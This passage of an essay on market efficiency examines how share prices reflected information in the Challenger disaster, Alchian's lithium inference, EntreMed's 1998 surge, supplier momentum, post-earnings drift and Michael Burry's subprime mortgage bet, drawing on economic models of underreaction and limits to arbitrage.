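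Newspapers began to focus on Thiokol within days, although popular accounts compare the hours the market took with the months the commission took. The morning after the explosion, the *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which would have pointed to Martin Marietta. The *Chicago Sun-Times* carried speculation about the boosters, and it was the only paper to report how much further Thiokol's shares had fallen. By 3 February the *Times* was scrutinizing Thiokol most closely. On 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, showed at a press conference that the material in the booster's seals loses its springiness in the cold. The price was therefore about six days ahead of the press and two weeks ahead of a public explanation. But it pointed only to a company, so an engineer trying to make the next flight safe would have learned nothing from it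 about seals or temperature.

### The size of the loss

The accident was bad news for every NASA contractor. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Frederick, Blose and colleagues, 1996) found a significantly negative average abnormal return on the contractors' shares that day. Thiokol depended on NASA more than the others did, which *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), a sceptical post on the blog Information Transfer Economics, offers as a reason for its larger fall.

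Maloney and Mulherin had tested the idea. NASA accounted for 18% of Thiokol's sales and 8.5% to 12% of the others'. If shares had fallen in proportion to those figures, Thiokol's would have lost about 4.5%. Sales are only a rough guide to profits, but only a very large difference in profitability would account for the other seven percentage points of its fall.

The fall wiped about $200 million off the value of the company. Maloney and Mulherin compare this with what the accident went on to cost it:

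- $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families.
- $10 million in forfeited payments from NASA.
- About $40 million in lost profit on $409 million of repair work that Thiokol did at cost, assuming a normal margin of 10%.
- About $150 million in lost profit on a $1.5 billion contract for the next generation of boosters, for which Thiokol stopped bidding in 1988.

The total is $207 million, but it matches the fall in Thiokol's market value less closely than it seems to. Nearly three quarters of it comes from one contract that Thiokol might not have won anyway, and the estimate does not discount profits that were years away. If 4.5 points of the fall reflected the general setback to the shuttle, investors expected being at fault to cost Thiokol only about $125 million. The fall was still the right order of magnitude, which is impressive for one afternoon of trading.

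### The missing sellers

Somebody must have brought the information to the market, and Maloney and Mulherin tried to find out who. They found no reported trades by Thiokol insiders on the day of the explosion. The closest in time was a divisional officer's sale of 5,000 shares on 24 February. Engineers and junior managers could still have traded on the day, because the law did not require them to report their trades.

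Traders who knew the cause would also have gained little. Between the explosion and the halt, 52,500 Thiokol shares changed hands in New York. If all the sellers had known the cause, together they would have avoided a loss of about $114,000. Someone who knew that the other three companies were blameless could have bought their shares as they fell and sold at the close, for a gain of 0.5% on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%.

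The largest single price change, from $37 to $35, came while nobody could trade the shares in New York, so it looks more like Milgrom and Stokey's price changes without trade than like Kyle's model. Traders could learn from the halt, since everyone could see which of the four companies had stopped trading. Maloney and Mulherin suggest that traders on the exchange floor may have worked out who was behind the early sell orders, or telephoned rocket scientists, but they could not detect how any informed trader had moved the price.

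Retellings are often more confident. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Order Books*, an online essay from Freeport Logbook, says Maloney and Mulherin ruled out insider trading, and it credits the fall to the pooled knowledge of thousands of analysts, suppliers and former employees. Maloney and Mulherin neither ruled out insider trading nor credited the fall to pooled knowledge. The professional analysts they could trace had no inkling of the problem. Kidder Peabody's analysts were bullish about Thiokol the day before the launch, and several other brokerages called the fall an overreaction afterwards.

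### The night before

A few people had warned of this failure before the launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the warning almost hour by hour through the evening of 27 January, though Maloney and Mulherin place it on the morning of the launch. Each booster was a stack of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the rings had been at 53°F. When engineers took those boosters apart, they found that gas had blown past the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. They expected the rings to be below 30°F on the morning of 28 January.

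Cold rubber is harder and takes longer to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, compared filling a gap with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening Thiokol's vice president of engineering told NASA by telephone that the company recommended against launching below 53°F.

NASA's managers objected, and one called himself "appalled". The engineers' evidence had a weak point, because gas had also got past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he said he had no data to do so. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately and did so for about thirty minutes. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching.

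The vice president later told the commission that they had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, described the same impossible burden of proof in *40 years after Challenger, lingering guilt and lessons learned* (The Public's Radio). Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard of the objection. The commission heard about the argument on 10 February, when Thiokol's Allan McDonald described it in a closed session. That was thirteen days after the explosion, whereas the share price had pointed to Thiokol within an afternoon.

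The engineers' knowledge had not reached the price before the launch. Thiokol's shares were up slightly that morning, and Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual volume or short selling around earlier launches. The problem was not a complete secret, since the company had asked for help with it at a meeting of automotive engineers in October 1985. But even if traders had been well informed, the price might not have moved noticeably. If the cold had added ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost shareholders 12%, the shares should have fallen by 1.2%, which is less than they typically moved in a day. Thiokol also made salt and chemicals, so its shares were a poor way to bet on a rubber ring. The engineers took their conclusion to the people who could stop the launch, and had to persuade them.

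The engineers knew of the danger before Thiokol's share price reflected it, and the public learned of it afterwards, but it is less clear that the engineers were also ahead of the price on the cause of the explosion. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly writes that the propellant experts had expected a leaking joint to destroy the boosters at ignition. As the shuttle cleared the tower, a colleague whispered that they had just dodged a bullet. After the explosion, Boisjoly sat in his office in shock. He concluded that a joint had failed only when another colleague, within a day of the launch, thought he could see a plume of flame on the video. The people selling Thiokol shares that afternoon may have settled on the right company before he did, but they could hardly have explained the failure as he could, and he needed only that one observation to do so.

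### Alchian and the bomb

Three decades earlier, the economist Armen Alchian had reasoned in the other direction, using share prices to infer a secret. He worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the American military, and its physicists would not tell him which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb. He used a government yearbook to find the companies that produced the candidates, among them lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium, and then checked their share prices. One, the Lithium Corporation of America's, had shot up. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it. He had identified the right metal, and on 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first bomb with solid lithium fuel.

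Alchian recalled the price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before he wrote the memorandum in January. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, checked this against old newspapers. The shares fell to $3.50 in mid-September 1953 and ended the year at $5.125, slightly below their price at the start of the year. They passed $13 on 23 March 1954, three weeks after the test, and finished that year at $28.75. So either the rise Alchian saw was much smaller than he remembered or he wrote the memorandum later. Nobody can check which, because RAND destroyed the memorandum.

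Newhard interprets his results as confirming Alchian's, but his strongest results come from after the test. Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, ran an event study on late 1953, the period Alchian described. With January to July as the baseline for normal returns, the lithium company's gains were statistically significant from mid-November into mid-December, except for a short break. The result weakened when he ended the baseline a month earlier. When he added most of 1954 to the baseline, the gains were generally not significant until the end of March.

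Investors also had an ordinary reason to buy the shares. On 30 November the company reported a profit of $113,000 for nine months, up from $16,000 a year earlier, and demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was growing. Lithium's role in the bomb was not a well-kept secret either. In 1952 *Popular Science* had suggested calling lithium "the H Bomb metal", while admitting that its use as fuel was speculation. On 28 January 1954, possibly the same month Alchian wrote down his answer, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb and named the Lithium Corporation as a producer.

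His method still differed from following a price. He started with a question and a list of candidates, and he assumed that a government building bombs would buy the metal in quantity. He used the share price as one more piece of evidence and reached a conclusion that the people buying the shares need not have held. He produced an insight, but it came after the price and was new only to outsiders, since physicists in the same institute already knew it.

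### Luck, selection and short lists

Thiokol was one of four suspects. If investors had been picking one at random, they would have been right a quarter of the time. Take someone who thought it equally likely that investors can always identify the culprit and that they only guess. After Challenger, that person should be 80% confident in the first view:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25} = 0.8$$

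This calculation is generous because it assumes that we would have heard about the case whatever the shares had done, and nobody tells the story of an accident after which the wrong company's shares fell. Freeport Logbook openly presents its ten examples, which include Challenger and lithium, as the ones that "earn the claim". If people pass on only the successes, another success is weak evidence about how often prices get it right. HumbleDollar (2021), a personal-finance site, calls Challenger more the exception than the rule. The best way to find out would be to study every accident of a given type, and Maloney and Mulherin cite a 1989 study of airline crashes by Mitchell and Maloney as finding the market similarly good at detecting fault.

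The traders' task was also much easier than the commission's. They had to choose among a few listed companies, while the investigators had to find a physical cause that could have been anywhere. The commission also blamed NASA's decision-making, but NASA has no shares for traders to sell. Similarly, Alchian could find the metal only because it was on his list and a small company produced little else. The main producers of several other metals were so large and varied that a military order would barely have moved their shares.

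### Managers who learn from their own share price

Unlike Alchian, who was an outsider, company managers know far more about their business than most investors, so they may have little to learn from its share price. In their 2012 review, *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, Philip Bond, Alex Edmans and Itay Goldstein distinguish how well a price forecasts a company's value from how much it reveals that helps someone make a better decision. A price that only reflects what managers already know can forecast value well but do little to improve their decisions. The fall in Thiokol's share price is a fair example, since it informed the public but was of little use to the engineers who had argued about the seals the night before the launch.

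Mergers offer a test of whether managers learn from prices, because companies can still call off a deal after seeing how investors respond to its announcement. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that the market's reaction to the announcement predicts whether the companies complete the deal. Luo infers that managers take information from the price, reporting that the pattern is not explained by investors foreseeing which deals will collapse or by their view of the deal's quality at the announcement. The link appears stronger where cancelling is easier, and Luo also found it stronger where investors have more information that the companies lack.

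These managers are learning from people outside the company. They can't tell from a 4% fall whether investors think the bid is too high or the two businesses are a poor fit. But unlike a follower, they have their own analysis, and an unexpected fall is a reason to recheck it.

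## EntreMed, 1997 to 1998: published news that waited five months

The case of EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Rockville, Maryland, is nearly the reverse of Thiokol's. Anyone could read the relevant information in a leading scientific journal, but the share price took more than five months to respond, and then it probably rose too far.

The information came from the laboratory of Judah Folkman, a surgeon at Children's Hospital in Boston. Since the early 1970s Folkman had argued that tumours release proteins that make tiny blood vessels grow towards them and feed them. Some experts called the idea "fantasy", according to the Harvard Gazette (2005). By 1997 Folkman's group had found a natural protein, endostatin, that blocked the growth of these vessels and shrank tumours in mice. EntreMed held the licence to develop endostatin and a related protein, angiostatin.

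*Nature* put the endostatin results on its cover in late November 1997, and newspapers including the *New York Times* reported them. In March 1998 EntreMed presented seven research summaries on angiostatin at a large American cancer conference. Its shares closed at $12.06 on Friday 1 May.

That Sunday the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about the two proteins. On Monday the shares opened at $85, fell to around $50 by mid-morning and closed at $51.81. That day 23.5 million shares changed hands, almost twice the 12.3 million outstanding. The company's market value had risen from about $150 million before the weekend to about $640 million at Monday's close. Other biotechnology shares rose too, and EntreMed's closed above $30 in each of the next three weeks.

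### How much of the story was new

Cohen and Frazzini (2008), in *Economic Links and Predictable Returns*, cite the episode, which Huberman and Regev described in a 2001 study, as a case of investors overlooking important news about a company. The newspaper article did add some new information. David Steinberg, an analyst who followed EntreMed, told Strickland of the trade publication BioWorld that most of it was "old news", but he had not known when human trials would start, or that the head of the National Cancer Institute considered the proteins its top priority. The article also reported that the Nobel laureate James Watson had compared Folkman's likely place in history to Darwin's. Most investors cannot judge an experiment on mice, so Watson's opinion may reasonably have changed theirs.

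These additions would have to be worth about $40 a share for the price to have been right on both Friday and Monday. Steinberg's target, set before the story, was $22. If he was about right, the price had left out about $10 of the value of the published results for five months, and on Monday it was about $30 too high. One analyst's target is only a rough gauge.

Someone who bought at Monday's opening price had lost 39% by the close. Anyone who took the rise as evidence about cancer treatment would also have been misled, because there were no new experimental results over the weekend.

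### What happened to the drug

Folkman was right that tumours recruit their own blood supply, and by 2005, according to the Harvard Gazette, no doctor doubted it. But Smaglik's *Activity Shifts On Angiogenesis Research Plans* reports that in the autumn of 1998 a laboratory at the National Cancer Institute questioned whether endostatin was viable. The institute later explained that its scientists had failed to reproduce the results partly because the mouse protein stopped working when Folkman's laboratory shipped it. In February 1999 two of them repeated the experiments in Folkman's laboratory and confirmed the published findings.

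In the same month the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb returned angiostatin to EntreMed, its partner in developing the drug. EntreMed's chief executive told Osborne, another BioWorld reporter, that one batch would work beautifully and the next would not. The shares fell 47% in a day, nearly to their price before the *Times* story.

| Date | Share price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 1998 | $12.06 | Last close before the story |
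| 4 May 1998, opening | $85.00 | First trading after the story |
| 4 May 1998, close | $51.81 | |
| February 1999 | $24.50, then $12.88 | Bristol-Myers returned angiostatin |
| March 2000 | about $60 | EntreMed planned to sell 2 million shares for $119.7 million |
| Mid-2000 | $22.00 | It sold 1 million shares instead |

The figures for 2000 come from Pihl-Carey's report of the smaller sale. In the first trials in people, patients tolerated endostatin well, but its effect on tumours was "minimal at best", according to the review *Tumor Angiogenesis*. In a later trial on 42 patients with neuroendocrine tumours, none had a clinically relevant response. EntreMed gave up all rights to both proteins in 2004, according to BioCentury's *EntreMed transfers its angiostatin, endostatin rights* (2004). Regulators in China have approved endostatin for lung cancer, but as of 2021 no others had, according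 to *Angiogenesis Inhibitors for Head and Neck Squamous Cell Carcinoma Treatment*. On the day Celgene, another drug company, agreed to invest in EntreMed, BioWorld reported that the shares had jumped 39.5%, to $1.20.

The failure doesn't prove that $52 was too high in May 1998. A drug with a one-in-ten chance of treating many cancers is worth a great deal, even though it will probably fail. But a sceptic who thought the price was too high would have had trouble profiting. *Short selling* means selling a borrowed asset to profit if its price falls. Anyone who sold EntreMed short at $52 and held on would have been losing money again in March 2000, before the bet eventually paid off.

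### Traders who ignore the price, and traders who look at nothing else

A *Nature* cover story is about as public as a scientific result can be, so the five-month delay counts against even Fama's semi-strong form of efficiency. Hong and Stein (1999) offer an explanation for such delays in *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*. Their model has two kinds of trader, neither fully rational. *Newswatchers* each learn part of the news about a company but do not work out from the price what other newswatchers know. *Momentum traders* are followers, since they look only at how the price has recently moved and do not analyze the company.

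Suppose a share trades at $100 and news makes it worth $109. The news comes in three pieces worth $3 each, and there are three equal groups of newswatchers. Each group learns a different piece in the first period. The pieces then pass from group to group, so each group knows two in the second period and all three in the third. Every group would therefore pay $103, then $106, then $109, and the price rises by $3 a period.

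In the first period, the price rises by a third of the value of the news, because each group of newswatchers knows a third of it. Anyone who understood this could multiply the first $3 rise by three and offer $109 at once. The students in Plott and Sunder's ninth market learned to make this kind of inference, but Hong and Stein's newswatchers never do.

The slow rise creates an opportunity for momentum traders. Suppose, to simplify, that they buy after a rise and sell one period later, and that they buy enough to push the price up by half of the previous period's change. If $N_t$ is what the newswatchers alone would pay, the price is

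$$P_t = N_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{t-1} - P_{t-2})$$

| Period | Newswatchers would pay | Price | Gain per share from buying now and selling next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | |
| 1 | $103 | $103.00 | |
| 2 | $106 | $107.50 | +$3.75 |
| 3 | $109 | $111.25 | −$0.38 |
| 4 | $109 | $110.88 | −$2.06 |
| 5 | $109 | $108.81 | |

The first momentum traders buy at $107.50 and make $3.75 a share. Those who buy a period later have seen an even bigger price rise, but no more news is coming, and their own buying has pushed the price above $109. They lose a little, and the next group loses about $2. The price then fluctuates around $109 and settles there.

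Momentum traders do not know which group they are in, because a price rise looks the same whether the news is fresh or already fully reflected in the price. Over the whole episode, their gains and losses almost cancel. If they had bought only enough to move the price by a quarter of its last change, the early gains would have outweighed the late losses, so a moderate number of them can keep making money.

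EntreMed fits the first half of this model better than the second. Cancer researchers and a few analysts knew about the mouse results in November, while most investors did not. But the front-page story then reached everyone at once, and the shares went from $12 to $85 before there was a trend to follow, rather than rising gradually. An article can move a price by reaching people who had missed the argument, as two essays did in 2025 and 2026, but a model of slow diffusion does not settle whether those people then pay too much.

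### A golf company and its supplier

One case can't show how common such delays are. Cohen and Frazzini looked for them among suppliers and their customers. American companies must name in their accounts any customer that provides more than a tenth of their sales, so investors can look up which suppliers will suffer when a big customer is in trouble.

In 2001 Coastcast made golf club heads, and about half of its sales went to Callaway, the golf equipment company. On 8 June Callaway cut its forecast of second-quarter revenue from $300 million to $250 million, and its expected profit fell by about half. Callaway's shares fell 30% in two days, but Coastcast's did not move. Analysts left their forecasts of Coastcast's earnings unchanged, and all of them still recommended buying. Cohen and Frazzini found no news article from the next two months that mentioned the company. On 19 July Coastcast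 announced a loss. Someone who sold Coastcast short on Callaway's news would have made 20% in two months.

To test for a general pattern, Cohen and Frazzini used 11,484 customer relationships between 1980 and 2004. At the start of each month they ranked suppliers by how their customers' shares had done the month before. They then followed a portfolio that bought the top fifth and sold the bottom fifth short. It earned 1.55% a month beyond what the standard measures of risk would explain, or 18.6% a year. They also measured how much of the response came immediately:

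$$\text{share of response in the first month} = \frac{\text{return in the first month}}{\text{return in the first month} + \text{return over the next six}}$$

The figure was 94% for the customers' own shares, which is not statistically different from 100%, and 60% for the suppliers' shares. The customers' share prices were therefore close to right within the month, while the suppliers' took half a year to catch up.

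Cohen and Frazzini attribute this to *limited attention*. Investors can follow only so many companies, and a specialist in golf equipment may not follow the makers of metal castings. Their best evidence is that mutual fund managers who held both the customer and the supplier traded the supplier's shares when news about the customer came out, while managers who held only the supplier reacted about a quarter later. The delay was smaller when more of a supplier's owners also held its customer.

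Most of the profit came from suppliers whose customers had bad news. Limited attention could explain this, but so could the cost of short selling, since an investor who spots good news can buy the shares, while one who spots bad news and doesn't own them has to borrow them to sell.

Later work weakens the case for attention without removing it. *Customer Momentum* (2023) repeats the test with data up to 2018 and finds the same pattern. Part of the pattern seems to reflect a more general tendency for small companies' shares to lag behind those of large ones, since customers in the sample are usually much larger than their suppliers. Among pairs closest in size, the effect was between a half and a quarter as strong. The study also measured attention by whether trading in the supplier's shares rose on the day its customer announced earnings. The delay was larger for links that attracted little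 trading, but only when small companies were given the same weight as large ones.

Ali and Hirshleifer (2017), in *Shared Analyst Coverage*, linked companies covered by the same analysts. The returns of linked companies predicted a share's later returns strongly enough to earn 1.68% a month, and once they accounted for this, the customer effect was no longer significant. Inattention alone doesn't easily explain the delay in prices, because at least one analyst was paid to follow both companies in each pair. An analyst who sees the link still has to publish it, and clients still have to trade on it.

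### The drift after earnings

The delay economists have studied longest is in how prices respond to a company's own announcements. Ball and Brown's 1968 study of annual earnings also found that prices kept moving in the same direction after the announcement, which economists call *post-earnings announcement drift*. For decades, investors could profit over the following weeks by buying shares after surprisingly good results and selling others short after surprisingly bad ones.

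Some of the evidence again suggested that attention mattered. Cohen and Frazzini cite DellaVigna and Pollet's finding that the drift was larger after announcements on Fridays, when investors may be thinking about the weekend. *Customer Momentum* summarises Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh's finding that prices reacted less at first and drifted more afterwards when many companies reported on the same day.

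The drift has since mostly disappeared. Martineau, in *Rest in Peace Post-Earnings Announcement Drift*, studied 312,462 announcements between 1984 and 2019 and compared each company's earnings with analysts' forecasts. Since 2006, the surprise has not predicted returns over the next 60 trading days, except for the smallest companies (those below the 20th percentile of New York Stock Exchange market values). It stopped predicting theirs in 2016. Prices on the day of the announcement now respond about six times as strongly to a given surprise as they did in the late 1980s, or three times for the smallest companies.

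The drift that MacKinlay found before announcements has also weakened, so traders have not simply become better at guessing the results early. More of the news now enters the price on the day of the announcement, often before anybody trades. Martineau points out that most dealers are now high-frequency trading firms, whose programs read the results and change their quotes. In Kyle's model, information reaches the price through orders, but here the dealer does the analysis. A follower who looks at the price that evening has lost very little by waiting.

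Two papers published in 2025 argue that the drift survives. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* describes how the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam tried to explain the disagreement. He rebuilt the strategy behind one of the papers with American data from 2001 to 2024 and calculated its t-statistic. This compares the size of an effect with the uncertainty of the estimate, and by convention should be about 2 or more. It was 2.18 with every company included and 1.43 without the smallest companies, which make up about 3% of the market's value. A t-statistic of 1.43 is weak evidence for or against a drift. Kettell, McInnis and Zhao, in *PEAD Declined over time*, agree that it has declined significantly.

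The delay before news about customers reaches suppliers' stock prices has shrunk too. In *Customer Momentum*, the portfolio's monthly return fell after 2004 from 1.5% to 0.6% with companies weighted equally. With larger companies weighted more heavily, it fell from 1.3% to 0.6%, and that 0.6% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper attributes the decline to investors reading about the effect and trading on it. If so, Cohen and Frazzini's insight about prices reached prices through a published article. The timing only partly fits, because the decline is measured from 2005 and the article came out in August 2008. Cheaper and faster trading could have caused much of the decline.

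An earnings surprise is also the easiest kind of news to trade on, since a program only has to subtract a forecast from a reported number. Recognizing that bad news for Callaway is bad news for Coastcast takes one more fact, and judging whether a protein that shrinks tumours in mice will work in people takes years of training. Martineau's result is therefore little evidence of how quickly a price would reflect that kind of judgment today.

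*Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2024) comes closest to repeating the EntreMed weekend under controlled conditions. Fedyk compared articles on the front page of the Bloomberg terminal, which many professional investors use, with equally important articles available elsewhere on the terminal. In the first ten minutes, the front-page articles led to 240% more trading and 176% larger price changes. Prices fully reflected the front-page news within an hour, but took more than two days to reflect the rest.

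## The American housing market, 2005 to 2008: being right before the price moves

EntreMed's share price took five months to respond to public research, probably because few investors had noticed it. In the American mortgage market, Michael Burry noticed what the public documents implied. He bet heavily on his conclusion and explained it to his clients, but for most of two years the price did not move his way. Burry, a former neurology resident with no formal training in finance, ran Scion Capital, a hedge fund (a private investment fund for wealthy clients) in California.

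### Reading the prospectuses

Burry was interested in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit. Lenders sold most of these loans to Wall Street banks, which pooled them and sold bonds paid from the borrowers' repayments. Each pool backed a stack of bonds, or *tranches*. Investors in the top tranches were repaid first, and those in the bottom ones took the first losses in return for higher interest. Every bond came with a prospectus of about 130 pages, and a website supplied all of them for $100 a year. According to Lewis (2010), in *Betting on the Blind Side*, Burry scanned hundreds of them in late 2004 and early 2005 and read dozens, and he was certain that nobody else had, apart from the lawyers who wrote them.

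The filings showed lenders loosening their terms. In his lecture *Missteps to Mayhem*, Burry (2011) recalled that interest-only loans, on which the borrower at first repays none of the debt, rose within a year from 10% of subprime pools to often more than 40%. In some pools, 40% of the loans were for second or holiday homes. Lenders then began offering loans that let the borrower pay almost nothing each month and add the unpaid interest to the debt.

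Burry reasoned that house prices had outrun incomes, so they could keep rising only if lenders kept making it easier to borrow. Once lenders were offering nearly payment-free loans to the weakest borrowers, they could not make borrowing any easier, and prices would stop rising. Many borrowers had a low introductory rate for two years and were counting on higher prices to refinance before it ended. The rate on a loan made in early 2005 might jump from 6% to 11% in 2007. In *I Saw the Crisis Coming. Why Didn't the Fed?* (*New York Times*, 2010), Burry wrote that he had told clients in 2005 and 2006 to expect a meltdown in the second half of 2007.

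### Insurance on somebody else's bond

Burry had no good way to trade on his conclusion. He could not short the bonds, because the tranches were small and almost impossible to find. Shorting housebuilders' shares was a poor substitute, since the shares could keep rising for years.

He settled on the *credit default swap*, a contract that works like insurance on a bond. The buyer, who does not have to own the bond, pays a yearly premium, and if the bond fails to pay, the seller makes up the loss. In March 2005 banks sold these contracts on companies' bonds but not on subprime mortgage bonds, so Burry called seven banks and asked for them. Only Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs showed real interest. In May, Deutsche Bank sold him $10 million of insurance on each of six bonds. He had insurance on $750 million of mortgage bonds by the end of July and eventually on about $1.8 billion. He also bought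 insurance on $6.6 billion of the debt of companies exposed to housing, such as the insurer AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide.

The banks set the premium for insuring a bond by its credit rating. According to Lewis, it was about 0.2% a year for triple-A, the safest rating, and 2% for triple-B. A triple-B tranche would be worthless if its pool of loans lost just 7%. Two triple-B bonds cost the same to insure even if one depended on much worse loans, so Burry looked for the bonds with the worst loans. The premium reflected the rating agencies' opinion, but not anything more that a reader could learn from the prospectus.

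### The cost of being early

Insurance on $100 million of bonds at 2% a year costs $2 million a year. If the analysis is right but the price doesn't move for two years, the buyer has paid $4 million. If the bonds then become worthless, the buyer collects $100 million, so the bet is worth making if the chance of that is above 4%. But the buyer has to keep paying until then. At 2%, insurance on $1.8 billion costs $36 million a year, and Burry's fund was worth about $600 million in mid-2005.

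During 2006 the premiums for insuring subprime bonds fell, which lowered the value of his position. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 2% a year for three more years to insure $100 million of bonds, and new buyers can get the same insurance for 1.5%. The first buyer is paying $500,000 a year more than a new buyer would, so the contract has lost about $1.5 million in value. A fund has to report that loss immediately.

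Scion Capital's *2006 Third Quarter Letter* (October 2006) reported to clients that the fund had lost 17.36% in nine months, while the S&P 500 index of American shares had gained 8.53%. Credit default swaps accounted for 15.42 percentage points of the loss.

The letter also showed that the loans were failing. Each insured tranche had a cushion, the part of the pool that had to be written off before Scion could collect. For the riskiest bonds Scion had insured, loans that were at least 60 days late, in foreclosure or repossessed came to 1.47 times the cushion. Lenders were losing 30 to 45% of the loan on a foreclosed house, up from 10 to 15% at the start of the year. At a 45% loss, these loans would use up about two thirds of the cushion, and most of the borrowers' interest rates had not yet risen. Anyone who judged mortgages by the price of insuring them in 2006 would have concluded that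 they were getting safer.

Burry's clients had hired him to pick shares. In August 2005 he tried to raise a separate fund for the mortgage bet but failed. When he told his clients in October that they owned at least a billion dollars of this insurance, some asked why Goldman Sachs would sell it if it was such a good deal. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem gives the same reason for caution. One client wrote that apocalyptic forecasts about American markets "are rarely realized within limited horizons."

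By late 2006 many clients were demanding their money back. Burry moved the mortgage swaps into a *side pocket*, a part of the fund that clients cannot withdraw from. To raise cash he sold billions of dollars of his insurance on companies, much of it for less than a tenth of a cent per dollar insured. Within two years several of those companies had failed or nearly failed.

In June 2007 two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed, and an index of triple-B subprime bonds fell by nearly 20% in two weeks. Burry sold most of his swaps during 2007 and the rest by early 2008. His fund's total gain since 2000, after fees, rose from 135% in September 2006 to 489% in June 2008, so a client who stayed invested for those 21 months ended with about two and a half times their money.

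People who followed prices learned of the trouble about two years after Burry made his first trades. But the index fell fifteen months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, so the fall was still a useful warning to anyone worried about the wider economy.

### Other people's money

Economists call the costs and risks that stop people from correcting a wrong price *limits to arbitrage*. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), published eight years before Burry's first trade, gives the standard account. In its model, specialists know what an asset is worth and invest money for clients who do not. Clients can judge a specialist only by results, so after a loss they cannot tell whether the specialist is incompetent or the price has moved further from what the asset is worth. It can therefore be rational for them to withdraw their money.

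In the paper's numerical example, restated here in dollars, an asset is certain to be worth $100 in the end. Pessimistic noise traders on their own would price it at $70. Specialists have $20 for each unit of the asset and invest all of it, which raises the price to $90. The noise traders then become more pessimistic and would pay only $60. The price now depends on how the specialists' clients respond.

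| What clients do | Specialists' money per unit | Price | Share of the asset that specialists hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the fall) | $20.00 | $90.00 | 22.2% |
| Replace the money lost | $20.00 | $80.00 | 25.0% |
| Leave in what remains | $17.14 | $77.14 | 22.2% |
| Withdraw a further 20 cents per dollar lost | $16.36 | $76.36 | 21.4% |

In the last row, the specialists are selling at $76, although a buyer would earn 31% at that price and only 11% at $90, where they bought. They have the least money to invest when the opportunity is best. The withdrawals lower the price by less than a dollar here because the clients take out so little, but many of Burry's clients wanted to withdraw everything.

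A fund can forbid withdrawals, but Shleifer and Vishny note that few do, because clients fear getting stuck with a bad manager. Burry's clients had to commit their money for at least a year. Without that rule and the side pocket, the mortgage bet would probably not have survived 2006. His position was riskier than the one in Shleifer and Vishny's model, since he paid a premium every year and could have been wrong about the bonds.

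### The sellers and the salesmen

Burry blames new financial products for the fall in premiums while the loans were getting worse. One was the *synthetic collateralised debt obligation*, a bundle of credit default swaps whose investors collect the premiums and bear the losses. Another was the ABX, a set of indices that began trading in early 2006 and tracked the cost of insuring a fixed basket of subprime bonds. In Burry's account, both brought in many new sellers of insurance who wanted high yields without much analysis. The ABX also let pessimists easily bet against subprime bonds without reading a prospectus, and it gave the public a price to watch, where previously the cost of insuring a mortgage bond had mostly been a matter between one buyer and one bank.

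Even then, the dealers who had sold Burry the swaps supplied the values he reported to clients. He accuses them of understating those values until they held the same bet themselves, and says Goldman Sachs was moving to his side from December 2006. He is an interested party, but he quotes a Goldman executive's email, published by a Senate inquiry, that proposed to "start killing the shorts".

Meanwhile, the argument against subprime bonds spread through conversation. Lewis reports that in October 2005 a Goldman trader let slip that hedge funds were calling to ask how to copy Scion's trade. Burry had asked some of them to invest in his separate fund. He complained that if he explained the idea well enough to raise money, people thought they could do it themselves.

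Greg Lippmann, a trader at Deutsche Bank, built up a large position of the same kind. His managers disagreed with him about mortgages. According to the Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, they let him keep the position but told him to cover its premiums with the fees the bank would earn when he persuaded clients to make the same bet. He brought in an estimated $200 million this way in 2006.

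The hedge funds that Lippmann persuaded were following someone else's analysis, but unlike people who follow a price, they had heard the reasons. They also paid less in premiums because they bought later. John Paulson, whose hedge fund became famous for the trade, started a year after Burry. But Scion Capital told its clients that latecomers had a worse choice of bonds to insure, because banks no longer offered insurance on the weakest ones from 2005.

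### Waiting for everyone else

In Shleifer and Vishny's model the specialists do not have enough money. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, show that a price can stay wrong even when the people who know better have plenty. In their model, a price starts to exceed the asset's value on a date that nobody knows. Informed traders notice one after another, and none of them can tell whether they are among the first or the last. The price collapses only when enough of them have sold. Someone who sells too early misses further gains, while someone who sells too late takes the whole loss. So each trader keeps holding the asset as long as

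$$h < \frac{g - r}{\beta}$$

where $h$ is the trader's estimate of the chance, per year, that the collapse comes now if it has not come already. The price is growing at a rate $g$, a safe investment pays $r$, and $\beta$ is the fraction by which the price would fall. If the price is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than a safe investment and would fall by 30%, it pays to hold on until the chance of a collapse reaches a third a year, or about 3% a month.

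The price can therefore keep rising long after every informed trader knows it is too high. News can end the rise even if it contains little information, because it prompts everyone to sell at the same time. The trouble at the Bear Stearns funds in June 2007 may have partly had this effect.

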